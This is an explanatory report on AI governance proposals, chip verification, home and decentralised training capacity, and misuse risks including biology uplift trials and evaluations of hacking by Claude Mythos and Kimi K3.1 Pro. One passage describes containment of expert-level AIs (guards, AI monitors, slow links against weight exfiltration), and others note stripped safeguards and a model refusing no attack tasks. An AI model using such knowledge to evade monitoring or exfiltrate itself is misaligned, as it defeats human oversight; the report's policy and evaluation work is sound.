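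Auditors would then look for existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres, and sales records from Nvidia and TSMC should help trace the rest. Each country would move its chips to licensed sites that the other could inspect. The sites would need strong protection against hackers. Operators that train models would publish basic facts such as the size of each training run, and would have to prove that their computers were running the code they had declared.

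The equipment for that proof isn't ready, and Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that it would cost several billion dollars initially and then add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of a new data centre. Outside research gives some support to the general idea. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concluded that countries could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative technology, and some with only existing hardware.

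The plan's most intrusive measure is a switch built into the chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the chips would eventually contain cryptographic software that lets either government halt them at any time, with cruder switches until that is ready. An official in Beijing could then stop a data centre in Texas. The rationale is that a country that suspected cheating could respond within minutes, without bombing anything. American voters may find this very hard to accept, and a hacker who gained control of the switch could do enormous damage.

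Companies would keep developing AI inside the monitored sites, but only up to an agreed capability limit, which the two governments would raise together. The governments would also require companies to publish their research, partly so that nobody gained much from a secret discovery, and would end the release of new open-weight models after 2030.

In the mid-2030s the ceiling on AI capability would stop rising for some years, at about the level of the best human experts. During this pause, very large numbers of AIs at that level would work on how to make a more powerful system safe. Guards would search people leaving the data centres, other AIs would watch for suspicious behaviour, and the outgoing internet connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. If researchers still hadn't solved the safety problem by 2040, the pause could continue.

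The plan also includes a provision in case the deal fails. By then the world would have far more compute, so a new race might start with ten or a hundred times as much as the old one. To prevent this, each country would be able to destroy data centres built since the agreement. The plan calls this arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction", after the doctrine that kept the nuclear powers from attacking each other. Buteau discusses the term in *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan Not a Forecast*.

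### A treaty to halt the race

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a stricter agreement. MIRI is a Berkeley nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for more than twenty years, and its leaders called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They believe that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that would spare humanity, and that the people who built one first would die along with their competitors. Under the draft treaty, countries would halt the race to build one until they knew how to proceed safely. The treaty has no schedule for raising the limit.

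The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Its members would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute estimated for training GPT-6 Astra, and would monitor many smaller runs. Anyone with a group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to put it in a monitored facility. People could continue to use existing models, so a clinic could keep its note-taking software.

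Members would also ban certain research, a step well beyond controlling hardware. Without this ban, the limit on training would become less effective over time. If researchers found a way to train the same model with a hundredth of the compute, a run that the treaty allowed could produce a model it was meant to prevent.

Inspectors would find existing chips mainly by tracing sales, rather than by searching for secret buildings. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a cheater might not need a huge data centre. Inspectors could also use the chips themselves to confirm their location. A trusted server would send a chip a message, the chip would sign its reply with a secret key, and the delay would show roughly how far away the chip could be. But a thief who extracted the key could make another computer answer in the chip's place.

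MIRI's draft and Plan A begin with similar inspections but diverge later. Plan A argues that a complete halt would eventually collapse, and proposes using the years it lasts to make safer AI with the help of expert-level systems. Critics closer to MIRI's view doubt that anyone could keep millions of such systems under control. Members of the AI Futures Project replied that a shutdown is a serious option and might even be better than their own plan.

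One reader of their announcement proposed going further and destroying the chip factories, ASML's machines and many of the chips. If the agreement then failed, countries would need ten or twenty years to rebuild before they could race again. Kokotajlo worried that somebody might keep 100,000 GPUs. Under Plan A these would be a small fraction of the world's total, but if nearly all other chips had been destroyed, whoever kept them might rule the world. The reader answered that spies would probably discover the project, and that governments which had just destroyed their own factories would be willing to bomb it.

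### Would the United States and China agree?

Plan A puts the chance that something like it happens at only 5% to 20%. China's reasons to agree are easier to see than America's. China's government, like America's, has to worry about losing control of AI, and an enforced tie is attractive to whichever country is behind. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan put China's best models several months or more behind America's and described Chinese laboratories as short of compute. Export controls and a lack of money both contribute to the shortage.

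The same gap gives Americans a reason to refuse. If the United States insists on keeping its lead and China insists on equality, no agreement will satisfy both. One option considered for the plan is to give China a larger share of future compute and robots. That might help, but an American president would have to defend the concession at home.

Kokotajlo replies that the leading country should also be frightened. Superintelligence could endanger its owner and be very useful to a would-be dictator, whereas nuclear weapons almost never endanger the country that owns them and a president can't easily use them to become a dictator. Many Americans would therefore gain from a deal even if their country gave up an advantage. Kokotajlo also points to the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union coordinated closely against Germany while Soviet spies were stealing atomic secrets.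 But Germany was already at war with both countries. The danger from AI is still mostly a forecast, and a government can persuade itself that its rival's laboratories are the more urgent threat.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models, so slowing American companies would slow them too. This approach avoids negotiating everything at once, but American politicians would have to act before China offered anything in return.

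The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced regular talks on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reported that Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but didn't describe any, while China said in its account that the countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement contained this agreement.

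These announcements give officials a place to start, though none mentions counting chips or inspecting data centres. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends using the dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways to verify compliance. If the crisis that Plan A predicts occurs, governments will benefit from having already tested the inspection equipment.

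### How long would a deal last?

The record of arms control suggests planning for an agreement to last a decade or two. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about thirty years, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran less than three years after signing it. Plan A estimates a chance of about 50% that its deal would dissolve or badly weaken before 2040, which is why it doesn't propose simply stopping AI development and waiting.

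In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that inspections can show whether a country has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to keep obeying. A new president might hate the agreement, or one country might come to believe that it would win a race. Friedman also disputes the claim that the agreement needs no trust. Each side would have to trust the monitoring equipment, the people who decide what counts as a violation, and the other side's first declaration of its chips. It would also have to believe that inspectors weren't using their visits to steal secrets.

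The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the related problem that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. If American inspectors called a job in Shanghai forbidden training and the Chinese operator called it routine maintenance, nobody would have the authority to decide who was right. Each government could switch off the other's chips, which might turn a technical disagreement into a crisis. A joint tribunal could handle small cases, as long as both countries still wanted the agreement to survive.

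These objections weaken the claim that the deal would be "trustless" more than they weaken the case for a deal. Cold War treaties also depended on declarations and technical judgements, and they still reduced the number of warheads. They worked as long as both governments preferred them to the alternative. Plan A would also depend on that preference lasting, and its promise to destroy new data centres is meant to make leaving less profitable.

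### How many chips could inspectors find?

Plan A estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. The remaining 1.5% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 would be about 300,000, as many as in the data centre that Anthropic agreed to rent from xAI. The world would have many more chips by the time of a deal. Plan A's central estimate is that China could divert about 1.5 million H100-equivalents if it started a year ahead, which is more than Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

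They reply that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading laboratories had before the deal, and would have to hide its electricity use and staff for years. They give it about a 10% chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. These numbers come from the group's own model, and team members had different intuitions about this part of it and remain quite uncertain. Nobody has ever tried to find all the world's AI chips. Sales records are a good guide to the first buyer, but smugglers already get chips into China by reselling them through other countries. The group proposes to start tracking chips well before any deal, since each year without records makes the search harder.

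Better algorithms may be a more serious problem than hidden chips. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expected researchers to discover a method so efficient that it could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Monitoring large data centres would then achieve little. Another replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on having a lot of compute. Plan A would also slow research on algorithms, but regulators would find that much harder than counting chips.

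A third commenter illustrated the difficulty with an invented case. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about new training data, and its model seems slightly more capable than its test results show. By the time American officials raise the matter with India, companies in Europe and America have probably copied the method, and no government wants a diplomatic fight over a model that is slightly smoother to use. The officials are also busy with complaints about political bias and about a floating data centre that harms fish. Another participant reported that one of the plan's authors had since conceded that publishing all research wouldn't slow progress enough and that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators.

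Alexander accepts that Plan A can't last forever, because once a university-sized computer can train a dangerous model, anyone could hide a few such computers and no inspection system would catch them all. Alexander expects it to take perhaps a few decades to reach that point, because Plan A would deliberately slow the research that could bring it sooner.

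## What AI people can train and run on hardware they own

Nobody knows when a small computer will be able to train a dangerous model, but what small computers can do now is fairly easy to estimate. A gaming PC with the best graphics card can probably run models that score about as well on tests as the best models in the world did six to twelve months earlier. Training is far harder, and the same PC would need nearly 200,000 years to repeat the training of a current frontier model. Groups that pool computers over the internet have reached about a thousandth of the scale needed for that.

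### What a household or small firm can buy

The best gaming card for AI is Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory. The card cost less than $2,500 when Epoch AI studied home models in 2025. By September 2026 the cheapest one in Germany cost more than €5,200, about two and a half times Nvidia's list price, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026). American prices are similar, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*, but the card is hard to find. *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*, also from Tom's Hardware, reports that resellers were asking as much as $9,500.

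The main cause is a shortage of memory chips. Graphics cards, phones and AI data centres all need memory from the same few manufacturers, and the data centres' owners can pay more. The market researcher IDC estimates that long-term supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

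Prices of cheaper cards have risen too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics cards had become 35% more expensive in three months. Its figures are based on the cheapest card in stock in each of ten countries, so most buyers pay more. In the United States, the RTX 5050, an entry-level card, went from $310 to $420 in one month. That jump was unusually large, but across the ten countries the card still cost 41% more than its list price on average.

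A desktop AI machine has more memory than a gaming card, but the memory is slower. Nvidia's DGX Spark, for example, has 128 GB. A small firm could get the same amount of memory by putting four RTX 5090s in a server. The server would be much faster, but its cards alone can draw 2,300 watts, which is too much for a normal American household socket.

| Machine | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
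| Gaming PC with one RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB per second | At least $5,000 for the card |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB per second | $3,999 at its launch in October 2025 |
| Server with four RTX 5090s | 128 GB | 7,168 GB per second in total | At least $20,000 for the cards |

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read from memory each second. For running a model at home, it usually matters more than arithmetic speed.

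### Why memory matters so much

A computer needs quick access to a model's parameters because it uses them for every token it produces. A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. The space the parameters take up equals their number times the bytes used to store each.

Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2026, has 27 billion parameters. At the usual two bytes each, they take up 54 GB, which is too much for any gaming graphics card. Most people who run models at home therefore use a compressed version that stores each parameter in about four bits, or half a byte, and gives slightly worse answers. Epoch AI uses an average of 0.54 bytes per parameter for such versions, which comes to 14.6 GB for this model (27 billion × 0.54).

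The computer also needs memory for a cache, where it keeps its intermediate results for the conversation so far. Epoch AI allows about 7 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens and another 2 GB for software. With the model itself, that makes roughly 24 GB, which would just fit on Nvidia's previous top gaming card and fits easily on an RTX 5090. At 20,000 tokens, the cache grows to about 16 GB, and the total no longer fits even on the RTX 5090. Programmers have ways to shrink the cache, but a home agent that reads long files may still need far more memory than the model alone.

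Memory bandwidth limits the speed because the processor has to read all the parameters it uses from memory to produce each token. An RTX 5090 can read 14.6 GB about 123 times a second, so it can't write more than about 123 tokens a second with this model. The DGX Spark's limit is about 19. Either would be fast enough if the four-doctor clinic wanted a 700-token note after each consultation, which would take the RTX 5090 at least six seconds and the DGX Spark at least 37.

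Mixture-of-experts models avoid much of this reading, so they are well suited to machines with plenty of slow memory. They divide most of their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token. *The LLM Time Machine* reports that Qwen 3.6 27B beat comparable mixture-of-experts models on benchmarks, including one with 80 billion parameters, but ran slower than all of them on a home machine. It uses all 27 billion parameters for every token, while the others use about 3 billion. Alibaba also makes a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.6 that uses only 3 billion parameters at a time. It takes up about 19 GB, but the computer reads only about 1.6 GB per token, so the DGX Spark's limit rises to nearly 170 tokens a second.

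Most households still can't run the largest open-weight models. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, needs about 360 GB of memory even at four bits per parameter. Holding that much would take twelve RTX 5090s or three linked DGX Sparks. *The Hardware Stood Still* describes hobbyists who link several ordinary machines to run models this large, and predicts that 128 GB will remain the maximum for a single consumer machine until at least the end of 2026.

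Companies also get more out of each chip. Each time a processor reads a model's parameters from memory, it can use them for dozens of conversations before reading them again. A company with a steady stream of customers can do this all day, but a household usually has one question at a time, so its processor spends most of its time waiting for memory. Owning the hardware may still be worth it for privacy or security of access, but each token often costs more than it would from a company.

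### How far home models are behind

Epoch AI has measured the gap between the best models that fit on one gaming graphics card and the best models anywhere. It assumed that an RTX 4090 could hold a model of up to 28 billion parameters and an RTX 5090 one of up to 40 billion, then fitted a trend line to the top scores in each group. The models that fit on one card were a little over seven months behind on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, about six months behind on a broader index, and about twelve months behind in a ranking based on which answers people preferred.

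The data end in August 2025, before the memory shortage and several generations of models. Newer figures cover open-weight models of any size, most of which are too big for a gaming card. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put them four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, slightly further than in October 2025. The gap in scores was about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Models that fit on a gaming card should be further behind, so six to twelve months is still a reasonable guess for them.

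Public tests probably overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months where the questions were public and by eight to ten where they were private. Developers can train on public questions, sometimes by accident, or choose their training data with a particular test in mind. Epoch AI warns that small open models are especially likely to have been tuned this way. In the summer of 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten gave a more cautious estimate than four months, writing that open-weight models might need another six to twelve months to match Claude Fable 5.

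Most of these tests also consist of separate questions with fairly short answers, while an agent may have to complete hundreds of steps in a row. Suppose one mistake ruins a 100-step job. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of such jobs, and one that gets 97% right will finish only 5%, though the two could look almost equal on a test of single steps. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, but a weaker model will be worse at that too.

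Even frontier models with similar scores can perform very differently on practical tasks. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have almost the same score on its capabilities index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 points lower on the tasks. Neither met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. A home model that is eight months behind the frontier on an index could be much further behind on office work that takes a week.

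The comparison also leaves out how many copies of a model can run at once. An RTX 5090 running Qwen 3.6 27B day and night for a single user produces at most about 10 million tokens a day, or somewhat more if it works on several tasks at once. A company can split a large job among many copies and finish in an afternoon what would take the home machine months. This advantage is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the 2.6-fold growth in their arithmetic capacity, because newer chips also have better memory and exchange data faster.

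### Training on one machine

A frontier training run might take 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a little over half the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at its peak, but a realistic average during training is 40% of that, because chips spend part of the run waiting for data. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, one H100 would need about 40,000 years to finish the run.

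An RTX 5090 peaks at about 2.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. At 40% of that rate, the card would take about 190,000 years to complete the run. George Hotz's original tinybox, with its six AMD cards, would take about 54,000 years.

Memory limits the size of the model a gaming card can train, no matter how long the training runs. The usual training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer has to store each parameter, the latest correction to it and a record of earlier corrections. An RTX 5090 can therefore train a model of at most about 2 billion parameters without moving data in and out of slower memory, although it can run one twenty times that size.

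People can train small language models on hardware they own. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token of text, so training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. An RTX 5090 could do this in about 17 days. A student would learn a lot from doing it, but the model would be much worse than ones anyone can download for free.

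Most owners who want their own model will do better to adapt one that is already trained. A common method leaves the model's compressed parameters unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones, often less than 1% of the total. The clinic could use this method to train Qwen 3.6 to write like its doctors, probably within a day. The method couldn't supply the general ability that the model gained from its original training.

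### Pooling computers over the internet

About 700,000 RTX 5090s could complete the 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in 100 days if they worked together as efficiently as chips in a data centre. At $5,000 each, they would cost around $3.5 billion, less than the H100s needed for the same job. Many more than 700,000 gaming cards already exist, although most are slower than an RTX 5090.

Computers in different homes can't train a model together that well because training requires constant communication. Each chip processes a different batch of text and calculates how the parameters should change. The chips then have to combine their changes before starting on the next batch. In a data centre they may do this several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates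 that on ordinary home connections, which upload about 60 megabits per second, exchanging one round of changes for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days. Training needs around 235,000 rounds, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years.

Researchers have found several ways to reduce the traffic. In DiLoCo, each computer works through as many as 500 batches on its own before sharing the combined result. This greatly reduces communication but slightly lowers quality, and the loss grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a run spread over 10,000 sites would need six times as much calculation as a centralised one to produce an equally good model. To reduce traffic further, participants can send only the largest changes and round them off heavily.

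In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what was, to their knowledge, the largest decentralised training run. It combined these methods to train a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant trained for 20 minutes, then sent 64 of every 4,096 changes, at two bits each plus a label for its position, which made the messages 146 times smaller. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without permission. A validator checked whether each contribution improved the model, which made it harder for participants to cheat or copy, and a cryptocurrency network rewarded those who helped. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, about 17 at a time on average.

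The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, but did slightly worse on some other tests. The result is impressive because Meta trained its model in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, though LLaMA-2 dates from 2023.

The run also used data-centre hardware rather than home computers. The organisers expected each participant to have at least eight B200s, which are considerably more powerful than H100s. The participants' internet connections were probably unusually fast too. Lidin and colleagues say an exchange took 70 seconds at download speeds of no more than 500 megabits per second. But with 20 participants and messages of about 2 GB, each participant would have had to download nearly 40 GB, which takes more than ten minutes at that speed.

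Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, assuming six operations per parameter per token. That is about 0.1% of a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the same share that Astral Codex Ten gives for the largest successful decentralised run. It is about 0.05% of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

The company Pluralis has come closer to what supporters of home computing have in mind. It splits the model so that each device holds only some of the layers, which lets GPUs with little memory take part. In September 2025, more than 1,700 consumer GPUs helped Pluralis train a 7.5-billion-parameter model. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists two later runs, which mixed home GPUs with rented ones. The run that used more compute produced an 8.6-billion-parameter model trained on 532 billion tokens. That took about 2.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or 1/18,000 of the compute used in the frontier run.

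People can also train bigger models this way. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes the early stages of training a 100-billion-parameter model on single data-centre GPUs in different places, at about 65% of the speed of a comparable data centre. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to a model's quality until it has been trained on enough text, and this was only an early run.

Scattered computers are better suited to the stage after initial training, when developers often have a model attempt many problems and then adjust it to favour the attempts that worked. Most of the calculation goes into the attempts, which are inference, and separate computers can make them without waiting for one another. The start-up Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to improve a 32-billion-parameter model. In Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*, the attempts ran on Apple computers while a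 data-centre GPU updated the parameters. Home machines could therefore help a great deal to improve an open-weight model once somebody with a data centre has trained it.

Plan A estimates that a frontier run would need about 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world to make up for these losses. That is 350 to 700 million devices if there are around seven billion in total. To finish 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days, each would have to contribute roughly 80 to 170 billion useful operations a second. A recent phone can manage several times that in short bursts, so the estimate leaves some room for slow connections and devices that drop out. It may not leave enough, because nobody has trained a model on even a million devices. Alexander thinks the Chinese government might just be able to recruit enough devices, though not secretly.

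No volunteer project has come close to supplying enough computing power for the frontier run. The largest so far, Folding@home, simulates proteins for medical research and reached 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second at its peak. Epoch AI calculates that a network of that size could do about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days, roughly enough for GPT-4 but only 4% of the frontier run. Protein simulations are also easier to distribute than AI training because they split into pieces that hardly need to communicate. Paying people might attract more hardware than asking for volunteers. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same sum spent on AI hardware would be enough for a frontier run. But Bitcoin miners earn a currency they can sell immediately, and it isn't clear who would pay people to train a model that everyone can then download.

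Large companies are also learning to train one model at several sites, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes from training by a community with no central control. They can connect their own data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables, so their success is very weak evidence of what people could do with home broadband.

### How falling costs change the answer

The price of using a model of a given quality falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Neil Thompson of MIT and others, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell about five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimated a fall of about 13-fold a year. The estimates differ partly because prices have fallen much faster for some tasks than for others. Both are based largely on what companies charge for models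 they host, so they partly reflect competition, which doesn't help someone running a model on a home computer.

Home users benefit from better models. Qwen 3.6 27B beats Alibaba's earlier Qwen 3.5 on coding benchmarks, although the earlier model has 397 billion parameters and needs more than 200 GB at four bits per parameter. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) compares the best models that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro between May 2024 and May 2026. The laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB, but the top score on one index rose from 10 to 47. This was a large improvement, and people who already had the laptop got it at no extra cost. The article describes it as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, which reads too much into the index, since a model that scores 40 isn't twice as intelligent as one that scores 20.

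The price of an RTX 5090 graphics card has roughly doubled over the past year, although Alexander estimates that computation gets 30% cheaper each year over the long term. Osman (2026) predicts in *The Desktop Frontier* that in about 18 months, one of these cards will be able to run a model that matches GLM 5.2, one of the largest open-weight models of 2026. If so, a card may be a better purchase than its price suggests, because the models that fit on it keep improving. The forecast depends on developers continuing to release small models for free.

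Training at home will take much longer to become practical. One H100 costs about $40,000 and would need 40,000 years to do the frontier run. If the price of computation keeps falling by 30% a year, then in about 30 years $40,000 will buy enough hardware to do the run in one year. If better training methods also cut the computation needed for the same result by two-thirds every year, the wait would be only about seven years. That second assumption is much less certain, because a method that saves computation in a data centre may not work as well on a small machine.

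Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralised training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At those rates, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doesn't expect that to happen this decade, because the early growth started from almost nothing and later growth will require billions of dollars' worth of other people's hardware.

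The largest training runs will also grow in the meantime. If their compute kept growing fivefold a year for seven years, they would use nearly 80,000 times as much as today's. Power and money will probably slow that growth, but a household that could train its own equivalent of GPT-6 Astra by then would still be far behind the AI companies of the time.

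## How dangerous AI in many hands would be

A gaming PC can run models roughly as good as the best were six to twelve months earlier. Next year, people will probably be able to run a model at home that does much of what a frontier model can do today, with no company watching. How dangerous this is depends on how much such a model helps someone who wants to hurt people, whether it helps the intended victims more, and whether AI is close to superintelligence.

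People's views on how dangerous widely available AI would be largely predict which controls they will accept. Anyone who expects home models to stay about as dangerous as a good library has no reason to restrict them. People who think the models will be dangerous but help defenders more than attackers should want them to spread faster. If attackers gain more, it makes sense to keep the most capable models on company servers, though that alone doesn't justify putting inspectors in every data centre. Plan A's limits on training appeal mostly to people who also expect superintelligence soon.

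### Biological attacks

Very few people know how to make a dangerous virus, and a model that answers questions like an expert could increase their number. Researchers call the extra ability a person gets from AI "uplift". They usually measure it by comparing people given AI with people given only the internet.

Early trials found that AI models gave people little help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threats. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 trial in which OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild, statistically insignificant benefit. Anthropic found no significant benefit for 30 experts using Claude 3 that year. A later trial estimated the uplift from Claude Opus 4 at about 2.5-fold.

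The results for work done entirely on a computer are now fairly alarming. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. People who could use models from mid-2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests that both groups took. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices weren't getting the best out of them.

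Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried, and a few found test questions online. Making a virus also takes much more than answering questions correctly.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Half could use the leading models without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Someone who has stripped the safeguards from an open-weight model would have much the same help.

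Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further before failing. Pooling all the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. With only nine people finishing, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

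Some readers concluded that laboratory skill is a barrier that a chatbot can't remove. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this explanation by reading the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task included choices that required only a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) then succeeded at the hands-on work. Bad advice from the models had therefore caused many people to fail before lack of skill could. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

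This analysis came from RAND and SecureBio, which works to prevent biological attacks. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by other SecureBio staff (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), warns officials not to rely on would-be attackers' inexperience, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. People whose job is to prevent attacks may lean towards caution, but the count of 29 comes from the participants' own notebooks, and it makes the trial much less reassuring.

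*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, concludes that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. But it reports that AI agents have outperformed the median expert at some design and laboratory-automation tasks, so the physical work may not stay difficult. Open-weight models have almost certainly overtaken the mid-2025 models that both groups of novices used. A new laboratory trial with current models would therefore be much more useful than another computer-based test.

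These studies measure ability but not how many people want to use it. Hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic, and a person who only wants to kill strangers already has easier methods.

### Hacking and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding security flaws to release publicly. It gave the model to selected companies so they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

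In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier doubted that Anthropic's Mythos model was so exceptional. He pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable, and anyone could already use it. The company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. Schneier also suspected that Anthropic couldn't afford to run Mythos for everyone and that the model's reputation for being dangerous helped the company's valuation.

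AISI's own tests suggest that the advance was real, though Anthropic wasn't alone in making it. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026), Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest improvements AISI had seen in carrying out long attacks on simulated networks.

How soon people could download something similar matters more for private ownership. In July, the British institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build a working attack from a known flaw. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged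 76.2%.

Moonshot published the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. AISI compared it with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released to selected users in June, on three simulated company networks with ordinary protections such as antivirus software. On one network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder network, and neither model got through the hardest. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, notes that Kimi refused none of the tasks and that a successful attack cost about $42.

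One extra success in ten attempts could easily be luck, so either model could be the better one. Still, the results show that a model anyone can download can break into an entire simulated company. Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably too big to run on a gaming card, but a criminal could rent a server to run it.

AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It describes the gap as advance notice of what people will soon be able to do without a developer's safeguards. A restricted release can give defenders time to fix flaws before then. Mozilla, for example, used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, so nobody with Kimi can use those flaws against an up-to-date copy.

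Schneier expects attackers to have the advantage for now, because finding and exploiting flaws seems easier than finding and fixing them, and because many systems never get updates. In the long run, he expects defenders to win, since programmers will use AI to remove flaws before they release their software. This seems plausible for browsers, which update themselves, but it is much less reassuring for a clinic with a ten-year-old scanner that its manufacturer no longer supports.

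### The case for spreading AI widely

An attacker needs only one way in, while defenders have to protect every hospital, school and small business. No company can vet all of them, so a restricted release inevitably favours large, well-connected organisations. The clinic's technician and the volunteer who maintains a free program that thousands of firms use need a capable model as much as Mozilla does. If they can download one, they can also search their systems for flaws without sending the details to a supplier. AISI, which published the worrying results about Kimi, lists private hosting and some kinds of safety research among the benefits of open weights.

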